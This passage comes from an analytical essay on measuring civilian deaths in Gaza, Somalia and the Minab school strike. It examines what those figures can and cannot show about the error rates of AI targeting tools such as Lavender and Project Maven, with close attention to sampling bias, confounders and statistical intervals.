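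Their estimate was 64,260 deaths from injuries by 30 June 2024, with an interval of 55,298 to 78,525. According to LSHTM, the ministry had missed 41 percent of them, which implies that it had recorded about 38,000. Two of the three lists came from the ministry, so the study is not fully independent of it. Links between the lists could also bias the estimate in either direction. Families whose relatives had passed through a morgue had less reason to fill in the online form, which would shrink the overlap and make the estimate too high. But relatives with a working phone could both fill in the form and post an obituary, which would make it too low. The intervals from different plausible models of the same lists together spanned 47,457 to 88,332, a range entirely well above the ministry's count.

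### Asking households instead

A household survey can estimate deaths without relying on any list. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 households, ten at each of 200 places, that Palestinian interviewers carried out between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. One adult in each household named everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023, then said what had happened to each person. Asking for the names first makes it harder for respondents to include a dead relative from another household.

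Of the 9,729 people in these households, 393 had died violently, or 4 percent. The sample contained too many men and small households, so the researchers weighted it to match Gaza's population before the war, which lowered the share to 3.4 percent. That gives an estimate of 75,200 violent deaths, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry counted 49,090 over the same period, 35 percent fewer, so its detection probability was about 65 percent. The survey also found 8,540 more deaths from other causes than normal mortality would have produced, far fewer than some earlier projections.

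If the 393 deaths had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 7,300 deaths either way. The published margin is 11,600, because one bomb can kill several members of a household and hit the neighbours too. The Air Force's 6,000 solutions to 20 problems were also not independent, to a much greater degree.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for several biases in the survey. The interviewers could not reach households with no survivors. They also could not enter Rafah, Gaza City or the north, so they interviewed people who had fled those areas. If the people who stayed behind died at higher rates, the total could be 7 to 27 percent higher. The researchers also counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. These problems would make the estimate too low, while relatives who exaggerated would make it too high.

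### Disputes over the survey

In The Jewish Chronicle, the data analyst Mark Zlochin argues that the interviewers did not follow their own sampling plan. He says location data show that they kept to main roads and interviewed whoever was easy to reach. One team did about 8 percent of the interviews but recorded a quarter of the violent deaths. Another recorded about twice the death rate of the rest. In one place the first team found deaths in 10 of 20 households, while a different team a few buildings away found none.

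The researchers had examined the team that recorded the most deaths and found that three of its sites were in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families and five were in heavily bombed areas. Without that team, the estimate falls to 64,100, with an interval of 54,100 to 74,100. They say they noticed the anomalies early and discussed them, and that the results may reflect how concentrated the violence was.

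Leaving out the team with the most deaths is bound to lower the estimate, so that test alone is weak evidence. Zlochin's evidence about household size is stronger. The two unusual teams reported an average of 3.7 and 2.8 people per household, against 5.5 in Gaza as a whole, and far too few children. The survey counted households as they were before the war, so wartime deaths cannot explain their small size. Weighting corrects for household size, but not for any other differences between these families and the rest of Gaza.

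The criticism casts more doubt on the size of the undercount than on its existence. Zlochin calculates that leaving out both teams lowers the estimate by more than a fifth, to somewhere below 60,000, which puts the gap with the ministry's count within the margin of error. That would make it uncertain whether the ministry missed many deaths, but it would not support the claim that the ministry invented them. A smaller survey also points to a modest undercount. The medical charity MSF (2025) asked 436 households of its Palestinian staff about 2,523 people. Just over 2 percent had died, which is close to the ministry's rate, but the families of aid workers may have been safer than most.

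An earlier critic, the demographer Sergio DellaPergola, worried that families that split in two during the war could report the same death twice. Spagat replies convincingly that both halves would have to be among the 2,000 households interviewed out of roughly 400,000, which is very unlikely.

Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, estimate 78,318 conflict deaths by the end of 2024, with an interval of 70,614 to 87,504. Their model divides the reported toll by a reporting rate, and they took the range of that rate from Jamaluddine's three-list study. Dividing the reported toll of 45,541 by 0.59 gives about 77,200. They describe the closeness of their estimate to the household survey result as "robust mutual validation", but the agreement mostly reflects Jamaluddine's result carried forward six months. The independent evidence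 is the three-list study and the household survey, which used different methods and both found a large undercount.

The detection probability changes as crews dig out bodies and the committee approves old reports, so the same correction may not fit the current toll. UN figures put the ministry's toll at 45,541 at the end of 2024, while Spagat and colleagues use 49,090 for a period only five days longer, presumably because the ministry had since added earlier deaths. Dividing the current toll of 74,808 by 0.65, the correction from January 2025, gives about 115,000 deaths but would count such late additions twice. Renewed fighting could also have lowered the detection probability for newer deaths, so 115,000 could be too high or too low.

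### How many of the dead were fighters

A morgue clerk can record a man's death but usually cannot tell whether he fought. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call used the Israeli army's own intelligence to estimate how many of the dead were fighters. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that a classified database held 47,653 names of people whom military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 it listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. Together, these 8,900 were 17 percent of the 53,000 deaths the ministry had then counted, which leaves 83 percent as civilians.

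The army at first did not dispute the figures, saying only that counting dead militants was a complex process that drew on many intelligence sources. Three weeks later it asked to rephrase its answer and called the figures incorrect, without explaining why or giving its own. Israeli leaders had claimed much higher numbers. In January 2025 the outgoing chief of staff put the number of dead militants at 20,000. Intelligence sources told +972 that such numbers probably came from a regional command's estimate, which relied on field commanders' reports and did not identify the dead by name.

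A database of named fighters misses those whom nobody identified and people who fought without belonging to either group. The ministry's toll also misses deaths, so the 83 percent could be too high or too low. The next table shows how the civilian share depends on the number of fighters killed and the total number of deaths. The table's figure of 81,000 deaths is the ministry's toll of 53,000 divided by the survey's 65 percent.

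| Fighters killed | Civilian share of 53,000 recorded deaths | Civilian share of 81,000 estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 (certain deaths in the database) | 86 percent | 91 percent |
| 8,900 (with probable deaths) | 83 percent | 89 percent |
| 17,800 (if the database caught half) | 66 percent | 78 percent |
| 20,000 (the chief of staff's claim) | 62 percent | 75 percent |

The headline's "at least 83%" is therefore too strong. But civilians are a clear majority in every row, including the one that uses the army's own public claim. In 2024 Prime Minister Netanyahu put the ratio of civilians to militants at about one to one. If that were true of the 53,000 dead, 26,500 would be fighters, and the army's intelligence would have identified only a third of them.

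The database can also wrongly record civilians as fighters. A source who had accompanied troops told +972 that people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". The source was describing reports from the field, and the database supposedly requires specific intelligence for each name. Still, it could include civilians like Basim Razzo's relatives in Mosul, whom the coalition listed among the IS dead.

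The ages and sexes of the dead can be used to estimate the civilian share without relying on the army. Spagat and colleagues estimate that 32,900 men and 16,600 women aged 18 to 64 died violently. If all the fighters were men of those ages, and as many civilian men as women died, the 16,300 extra men were fighters. They would be 22 percent of the 75,200 dead, and the other 78 percent would be civilians. Sampling error alone widens this to roughly 69 to 87 percent.

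The assumption about civilian men is the weak point, because they may have run greater risks than women when they searched for food or dug through rubble. If 1.5 civilian men died for every woman, only 8,000 of the men were fighters and 89 percent of the dead were civilians. Children's deaths in the survey give some indication of such differences. Violent deaths included 23 boys and 16 girls aged 5 to 11, and 31 boys and 11 girls aged 12 to 17. These numbers are too small to settle the question, but teenage boys may have taken more risks, which would suggest that civilian men did too, or some of the boys may have been fighters, whom the method leaves out.

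Changes in the sex ratio over time are easier to interpret. According to the counts in *Comparative analysis and evolution of civilian versus combatant mortality ratios*, women and girls made up 22 percent of the dead in the 2014 Gaza war and 43 percent in the first three weeks of the 2023 war. Such a large rise is hard to explain unless civilians made up a much higher share of the dead, but it doesn't show whether any particular person was a civilian.

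### Why a good total cannot give the software's error rate

Even if everyone agreed on the number of dead and the share of civilians, it would still be unclear whether Lavender's claimed accuracy is correct. The next table compares two hypothetical campaigns in which each strike targets one supposed fighter.

| | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Dead fighters | 2,000 | 2,000 |
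| Dead civilians mistaken for fighters | 0 | 2,000 |
| Dead bystanders | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Total deaths | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Civilian share of deaths | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| Share of targets that were wrong | 0 percent | 50 percent |

A perfect list of the dead would look the same in both campaigns, even though the software would have chosen targets without error in campaign A and done no better than a coin toss in campaign B.

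To separate the two, someone would have to link each death to a strike, which the public records don't allow. Tech for Palestine publishes the ministry's list in machine-readable form, with each person's name, ID number, date of birth, sex, age and the source of the record, but not the place of death or the strike that caused it. The household survey did not record where people died either. An investigator would also have to know which strikes began with a suggestion from software, since the total includes deaths from shelling, gunfire and strikes that people planned without it. They would also need the name of the intended target, to tell a mistake from a death that the commander had foreseen and accepted.

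The totals set only a loose limit on the number of errors. If 32,900 men of fighting age died and 8,900 of them were fighters, about 24,000 were civilians. Anywhere from zero to all 24,000 could have died because software wrongly listed them.

The army's database could do more than the death toll to test Lavender. According to +972's sources, its 47,653 names come from internal documents that the army captured from the two armed groups, though the reporters could not verify this. If it is true, the army could check the 37,000 names that Lavender listed against evidence that the analysts who checked Lavender's sample in 2023 probably lacked. If, for example, 30,000 of the names were in the documents, the other 7,000, or 19 percent, might still include recent recruits or fighters whom the groups never recorded. The 19 percent would therefore be a starting point for closer checks and not yet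 an error rate. No such comparison seems to be public.

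## Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars lists each US strike in Somalia since 2007, whereas the public records from Gaza list deaths but not the strikes that caused them. The date when AI arrived in Somalia is also public. According to Manson's book, Maven's image recognition reached Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were fighting the insurgent group al-Shabaab, in December 2017. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept jointly published Shabibi's comparison of the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results.

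| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the extra deaths, citing other changes from the same period and calling it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

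Palantir, which joined the program after Google pulled out in 2018, replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians and helps the military win wars in a "responsible, precise, and technologically-dominant manner". It gave no error rate. The company could fairly object that figures from 2017 to 2019 describe an early version of Maven, but it would then need figures for the current one.

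### More strikes and deadlier strikes

Recorded deaths rose by a factor of 3.2, from 25 to 79. Strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, and deaths per strike by a factor of 1.3, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and about 19 from the increase in deaths per strike.

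Deaths per strike can be split into the share of strikes that were harmful and the deaths in each harmful strike. The share rose about 1.5-fold, from one in seven (about 9 of 64 strikes) to a little over one in five (about 32 of 153). Deaths in each harmful strike fell slightly, from 2.8 to 2.5.

More strikes cause more harm even if the error rate stays the same, and the 2019 strike at Barisha in Syria shows how detection software can lead to more strikes. Most American surveillance was focused on the Islamic State leader's compound, about 300 metres from the vehicle carrying Barakat and two friends. People had missed the vehicle, so without Maven there would probably have been no attack.

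A commander would answer that fighters in an overlooked vehicle could have killed American soldiers. Whether Barakat's vehicle was a threat is still in dispute. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the review's results.

Shabibi notes that the rise in strikes in Somalia is consistent with one of Maven's purposes, finding more targets faster, but the timing points to another cause. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) gives the number of air strikes in 2016, 2018 and 2019. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which tracked US drone strikes before Airwars took over its records, published reports for 2017. These are kept in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* archive.

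| Period | Air strikes | Strikes per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 14 | 1.2 |
| January to June 2017 | 2 | 0.3 |
| July to 19 December 2017 | 30 | 5.3 |
| 2018 | 47 | 3.9 |
| 2019 | 63 | 5.3 |

The jump came in July 2017, about five months before Maven arrived, and the pace afterwards was no higher. The surge might have faded without the software, but these counts give no evidence of that. The counts total less than Airwars' 153 because Airwars also includes ground raids and strikes that the United States has not acknowledged.

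### How much chance allows

The share of harmful strikes rose from 9 in 64 (14 percent) to 32 in 153 (21 percent). If the true share had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in four. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 18.

The periods contain too few strikes to tell whether the share stayed the same. A researcher would need nearly 500 strikes in each period to have a four in five chance of detecting a rise from 14 to 21 percent.

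Deaths per strike are even less stable, because a single incident can dominate them. In August 2017 a ground raid near the village of Bariire killed ten civilians, and the Bureau found substantial evidence that American troops were responsible. A year later an alleged strike near Basra killed at least ten members of one family, according to the journalist Amanda Sperber. If Airwars' totals include both incidents, leaving out the raid changes the rise in deaths per strike from 1.3-fold to 2.2-fold. Leaving out the family's deaths instead reduces it to 1.2-fold. Leaving out the raid is reasonable because software that finds objects in drone video has little to do with what soldiers do on the ground, but an analyst who did so would also have to leave out the ground raids after 2017.

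### Whether monitors looked equally hard

Both shares are based on recorded harm, so they depend on how likely monitors were to detect a harmful strike. If monitors found half of the harmful strikes before Maven and three quarters afterwards, the true numbers would be 18 of 64 and about 43 of 153, which is 28 percent in both periods.

Airwars' entries for 2018 suggest that this is realistic. They list 63 known or alleged US actions, 15 of them with reported civilian harm. Seven of those 15 reached Airwars through later fieldwork by Sperber or Amnesty International, or through files that the military released. Without these sources, two of the seven would still be listed, but without reported civilian harm, because the military had announced the strikes. The other five would not be listed. The share of actions with reported civilian harm would then be 8 in 58, or 14 percent, the same as before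 Maven.

It would be wrong to treat 14 percent as the correct figure for 2018. The seven incidents may well be real, and later fieldwork may also have uncovered some of the harm from before Maven. Amnesty's investigation covered strikes since early 2017, and Airwars spent nine months in 2019 reviewing every incident since 2007. The Airwars review raised the estimated death toll from 10–58 to 71–139, mostly through local Somali sources. Airwars therefore applied one method to both periods, which strengthens the comparison, but a reviewer in 2019 would probably have found it harder to trace witnesses and posts from 2016 than from 2018.

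A longer list can also contain more false entries. Airwars gives only 5 of the 15 harmful incidents in 2018 one of its two strongest grades, "fair" or "confirmed", and those 5 make up 8 percent of the 63 actions. For several of the others, it names Kenyan, Ethiopian or Somali forces as possibly responsible. Shabibi's totals almost certainly include such weaker cases. They add up to at least 104 deaths in four years, whereas Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 deaths in incidents with the two strongest grades for the whole campaign since 2007.

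New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) warns against using Airwars' count to compare periods of the war. New America, a think tank that keeps its own count, found that Airwars' total rose from 20 strikes in 2022 to 47 in 2023, while the number that the United States acknowledged rose only from 13 to 15. Most of the apparent escalation probably came from Turkish and other forces. Airwars' director, Emily Tripp, replied that broad criteria help to capture underreported incidents, which Airwars then asks the military to clarify. Broad criteria are good for finding cases, but they make the denominator of a rate unreliable.

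The same problem affects the years after Maven arrived. US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, denied military involvement in 21 of the events that Airwars recorded for 2019. If the denials are true and all 21 are among the 153 strikes, 132 remain. The share of harmful strikes would then be between 8 percent, if all 21 were harmful, and 24 percent, if none were. Even if the denials are true, some of the 21 could still be US strikes, because the CIA also carries out strikes in Somalia and neither confirms nor denies them.

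New America's figures are much lower. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) reports that New America counted 6 to 31 civilian deaths in 219 strikes during Trump's first term. Even the upper figure is less than half of what Airwars recorded for two of those four years. In August 2019, New America's *The U.S. Counterterrorism Air War in Somalia Hits All-Time Strike Peak* (2019) found no reported civilian casualties for that year, although the command's files for the first half of 2019 listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. New America's count is therefore probably too low, but a before-and-after comparison based on it would give a different answer.

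### What else changed in 2017

Even a perfectly measured rise would not show that Maven caused it, because other things that changed at about the same time could have affected the outcome. In Somalia, the most important of these confounders was a change in the rules for strikes.

Under President Obama, a strike outside a declared war zone needed elaborate White House approval. Commanders had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed these requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Shabibi adds that the military began to use private contractors more.

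Two American generals described the effect differently. Thomas Waldhauser, who led Africa Command, said in April 2017 that he would keep the near-certainty standard for civilian harm. Donald Bolduc, who commanded special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for choosing targets had "changed dramatically". Both could be right if the military kept its test for harm to bystanders but loosened its test for who counted as a target. Bolduc said that any man of military age was a legitimate target if he was seen with suspected al-Shabaab members in an area that supported the group. That definition would increase civilian deaths while reducing the number the military recorded as civilian.

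The looser rules could account for the whole rise, or they could have caused a larger rise that Maven partly offset. If the rules alone would have raised the share of harmful strikes from 14 to 28 percent, then Maven cut that share by a quarter, to the observed 21 percent. If the rules had no effect on the share, then Maven or some other change raised it by half.

Dividing the data at December 2017 makes it harder to separate Maven's effect from that of the rule change, because the "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules. By the Bureau's count, 30 of the 64 air strikes without Maven came between July and mid-December 2017, after the new rules took effect. A better design would compare those months with the two years that followed, when the rules were the same but Maven was in use. However, 30 strikes are too few for a precise estimate. If 5 of them had harmed civilians,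 the 95 percent interval would run from about 6 to 35 percent, which would include almost any plausible rate for the later period.

It is also unclear how much Maven was used after it arrived, because the number of strikes it aided is classified. Suppose it aided a tenth of them and the share of other strikes that harmed civilians stayed at 14 percent. For the overall share to reach 21 percent, about 83 percent of the Maven strikes would have had to harm civilians. If Maven instead doubled the share for its own strikes to 28 percent, the overall share would rise only to about 15 percent, a change too small to detect. The second possibility is easier to believe, because the early software made so many mistakes that some operators stopped using it.

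A strike in April 2018 shows the difficulty of a before-and-after comparison. It killed a woman and a child near the town of El Buur three months after Maven arrived, so it falls in the AI period. But the Pulitzer Center (2023) attributes the deaths to Americans who were operating under the loosened rules and mistook the two for one adult man, and it does not blame software.

The military may also be unable to tell which of its strikes involved AI, as its "no way of knowing" answer about the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi suggests. A spokesperson also told Airwars and The Independent that there was "no indication" that AI was involved in that strike. But if the military keeps no record of AI use, an investigation would find no indication of it even if someone had used it.

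The Somali figures therefore give no evidence that harm fell after Maven arrived, and they don't prove that AI raised it. They do make it hard to defend the claim that Maven halved the share of harmful strikes in most of the operations where it was used, because something else would have had to raise that share a great deal at the same time.

### What a comparison region or a longer record could add

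Researchers can separate the effect of new software from other changes by finding a place that had the other changes but not the software. They then subtract the change in outcomes there from the change in outcomes in the place that got the software. Economists call this difference in differences.

Suppose the share of harmful strikes in a comparison region without Maven rose from 10 to 17 percent over the same years. Somalia's share also rose by 7 points, so there would be no sign of an effect from Maven. If the comparison region's share had stayed at 10 percent, Somalia's entire rise would still be unexplained, and Maven would be a more likely cause.

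Yemen is an obvious comparison because the Trump administration loosened the rules there in the same month as in Somalia. The Bureau counted 125 US strikes in Yemen in 2017, three times as many as the year before and almost all before Maven's first use in combat anywhere. This is good evidence that looser rules can multiply strikes without help from AI. To test the effect on harm per strike, researchers would need to know that Maven was not used in Yemen in 2018 and 2019, and they would need a record of civilian harm there as thorough as the one for Somalia.

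The method assumes that, without the software, both places would have changed in the same way. This may not hold for Yemen, where strikes surged within a month of the reported rule change, while commanders in Somalia waited until July. Local battles, informants and the type of target also differed. Adding a second region would also increase the uncertainty from chance, because the comparison region has its own random variation.

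A longer record could show whether the share of harmful strikes changed with the software or with the rules. If the share had been rising since 2014, a further rise in 2018 would need no special explanation. If it jumped in July 2017, the rules would be the more likely cause, and if it jumped in early 2018, Maven would be. Researchers could also check whether the share fell when the rules became stricter while the software stayed in use.

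There is slight evidence of such a fall. Common Dreams (2022) reports that in the first 19 months of the Biden administration, Airwars recorded at least 16 US strikes in Somalia and found civilian casualties in one. That is 6 percent, but with so few strikes the 95 percent interval runs from less than 1 to about 30 percent. The United States had also moved its troops out of the country, and it is unclear how much the remaining drone crews used Maven.

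### An official rate of zero

The military's own figures are not a useful baseline. The Mail & Guardian's *US war in Somalia kills civilians* (2019) reports that the Pentagon told Congress in June 2018 that its operations in Somalia had caused no civilian casualties in 2017, and calls this a lie. If the Bureau was right about who was responsible for the deaths at Bariire, those deaths alone make the Pentagon's claim false.

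Amnesty investigated five strikes and found that they had killed at least 14 civilians, five of them children. Its researchers chose these strikes from more than 100, so the average of 2.8 deaths per strike can't be applied to the whole campaign. The investigation shows that the campaign's civilian death toll was not zero, but it doesn't establish a rate.

The command could have arrived at a count of zero civilian casualties without lying. Researchers who reviewed its methods found that it had assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing a single civilian witness. A spokesman said that al-Shabaab controlled many of the places and that the command could assess allegations in other ways. Amnesty interviewed seven people, including witnesses, about an August 2018 strike on a vehicle. The Intercept (2019) reports that the command had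 judged the allegations "non-credible", though the command's own assessment indicated that it did not know who had been in the vehicle. Sperber told the Columbia Journalism Review that she understood "not credible" to mean that the command lacked the information to verify a story. If so, the command was counting unresolved cases as strikes that harmed nobody.

By February 2020 the command had admitted two civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, both in the April 2018 strike, which it had at first said killed only "terrorists". By that count, no strikes harmed civilians before Maven, and one of about 110 did in the two years after. The increase came from the command reopening a case, not from Maven.

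This weak record has become thinner. In 2025 the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). The Trump administration had loosened the rules again, and the command carried out 124 strikes that year, more than under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden combined, according to DeCamp's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). The Pentagon still reports to Congress every year, but all the deaths it accepted for 2025 were in Yemen, so its number for Somalia is again zero.

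Anyone repeating Shabibi's comparison for the current version of Maven would have to rely on outside monitors, because the American command no longer says whom it believes it has killed. Turkish drones now also carry out strikes in Somalia, which complicates the monitors' counts.

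## What one disaster, the Minab school strike, says about a rate

Most of the harmful strikes in Somalia are recorded only as a few lines in a monitor's list. An American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab led to a military investigation, a UN inquiry and months of reporting. Critics of AI targeting cite the disaster as a warning, while Admiral Cooper compared the single open investigation with 13,629 munitions. Both relied on one event, which can show that an error is possible but gives little evidence of how often errors happen.

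### The strike and the inquiries

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that 170 to 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, and that three missiles hit the compound and killed at least 165 people. The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran counted two missiles and 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In a letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators cited reports that at least 175 people died, about 120 of them children.

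News outlets quote different tolls from Iranian state media. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives 168 deaths, most of them children, whereas a CNN report carried by KEYT gives 168 children and 14 adults. One outlet may have mistaken a total for a subtotal. The highest toll, 182, is 16 percent above the UN's. That difference matters for a count of deaths but not for a rate of harmful strikes, since every source describes one harmful strike.

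President Trump at first blamed Iran. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) recounts that by 11 March, military investigators had reached a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. They sent their findings to US Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was due to having to examine failures that went back years. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would hold the findings until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not published them on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

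Most of the public account therefore comes from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, the Los Angeles Times and CNN. The UN mission worked from interviews, satellite images and video, and the US government did not answer its requests for information. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. That means the error was in what the planners believed about the building, not in the missiles' accuracy.

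### A note in the wrong database

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a Revolutionary Guard base in a single compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. By 2018, painted walls and a football pitch were visible from above, according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which summarizes Bloomberg's investigation.

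An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the military's official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. The New Arab, citing CNN, reports that before the war, officials bypassed warnings that target data was years old.

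According to Bloomberg's sources, military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the Maven Smart System included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. The sources said some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also said no civilian harm specialist assessed the site before the strike.

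### Who or what failed

Many people blame the process rather than the AI. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected a common human error. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame the people who build target lists. The dates support them, because the fence went up before the Pentagon set up Maven in 2017. Misidentification was also common long before. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan, in which misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered for two decades.

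This argument shows that people could have made the same mistake without AI, but not that they would have made it that morning.

Bloomberg's sources say reliance on AI was one of the causes of the strike. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven cut the work of preparing proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and faster work leaves less time to notice that a target is a school. Crootof holds the Pentagon responsible but agrees that AI can quickly spread the effects of bad data. Crootof also cites an older case of automation bias. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes marked an Iranian airliner with a fighter jet icon, and the crew shot it down despite contradictory data, killing 290 people.

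Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". This division of labour is reasonable if the customer knows about it. If staff thought Maven was checking the files, while the company thought staff were doing it, then nobody was checking them.

How much Maven added is uncertain. dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, suspects that the building was already a target in an old contingency plan, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that it was an approved target, listed as a factory. If planners would have struck it on the first day anyway, Maven only saved them time. Reports also conflict on the role of Claude, the language model built into Maven. The Decoder repeats reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reported that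 it does not directly create targets. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, overstates the findings in the article, which also include old intelligence and staff cuts.

An analyst had already caught the Minab error in 2019, and ordinary software could have supplied the missing connection between two databases. Some people nevertheless conclude that better AI would have saved the children. Semafor argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because analysts missed subtle changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school. Since the strike, Palantir has given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. But a remedy designed after a disaster is almost bound to catch that disaster. Its value depends on how many other outdated files it would find and how many sound ones it would wrongly flag, so a fair test needs ordinary files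 as well as Minab's.

These explanations overlap more than their defenders suggest. Suppose the strike required an outdated file, a rushed review and misplaced trust in a recommendation. Removing any one would have prevented it, so each is fully a cause, and the question of what percentage of the blame belongs to AI has no answer. The outdated file has the best evidence, since dated satellite images support it. The evidence for misplaced trust comes from anonymous sources, and the claim about better AI is still a conjecture.

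### Which error rate includes Minab

An analyst calculating an error rate has to decide how to classify the strike, which depends on the reference standard and the part of the pipeline under test.

| Rate | Does Minab count as an error? |
|---|---|
| How often Maven's recommendations contradict the target database | No, because the database listed a military site |
| How often Maven recommends something that is not a military site | Yes |
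| How often the whole pipeline strikes the wrong target | Yes |
| How often AI causes an error that people alone would have avoided | Unknown |

A company could honestly leave Minab out of the rate in the first row, and a critic could honestly include it in the next two. Only the last row concerns the harm that AI adds. Filling it in requires a human baseline, which an inquiry into one strike can't provide.

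David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October 2026 that a human had made the final decision at Minab. Even if he is right, a decision support system could still have contributed to the error, because a human makes the final decision in every error that such a system contributes to.

Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the military had used AI in the 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq. They may all have been sincere if AI helped with some of the strikes in that wave but nobody recorded which ones.

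Such a gap in the records can reverse a comparison of error rates. Suppose AI aided 60 of 80 strikes, people planned the other 20 alone, and one of the 80 killed the wrong man. If that strike was among the 60, the error rate is 1.7 percent with AI and zero without it. If it was among the 20, the rate is zero with AI and 5 percent without it. Logging whether AI aided each strike would settle which case is true.

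### One error in 13,500 strikes

Cooper spoke of more than 13,000 strikes on Iran. If there were 13,500 and Minab was the only error, the observed rate is 1 in 13,500. The true rate, the one we would see if the same pipeline carried out millions of strikes, could be very different.

When errors are rare and independent, the chance of each outcome depends only on the expected number of errors, λ, which is the number of strikes times the true rate. The chance of no errors is *e*^(−λ), and the chance of exactly one is λ*e*^(−λ). A 95 percent interval leaves out the rates that make the actual result too surprising, with 2.5 percent at each end:

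- At the upper end, one error or none would be surprisingly few. Solving *e*^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 5.57, and 5.57 errors in 13,500 strikes is about 1 in 2,400.
- At the lower end, even one error would be surprisingly many. Solving 1 − *e*^(−λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 0.0253, or about 1 in 530,000.

The upper end of the interval is 220 times the lower end, so Cooper's count is compatible with a pipeline that makes one error in 3,000 strikes and with one that makes one in 300,000.

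The calculation also assumes that somebody chose this campaign for study before knowing about the error, but people are examining it largely because of Minab. Suppose that ten armies each carry out 13,500 strikes, all with a true error rate of 1 in 135,000. On average, they will make one error in total. If analysts study only the army that made it, they will get a rate of 1 in 13,500, which is ten times too high. Defenders of AI targeting could fairly raise this point against anyone who derives a rate from Minab alone.

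### When there are no errors at all

Suppose another army finishes a campaign without a single known error. Its observed rate is zero, but nobody should conclude that the true rate is zero. If each strike has a chance *p* of being an error, the chance that *n* independent strikes are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

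(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, and after 13,500 it could be 1 in 4,500. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. (The rule puts the whole 5 percent on one side, because a clean record has no lower limit to find.)

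The requirement grows quickly if the record is not clean.

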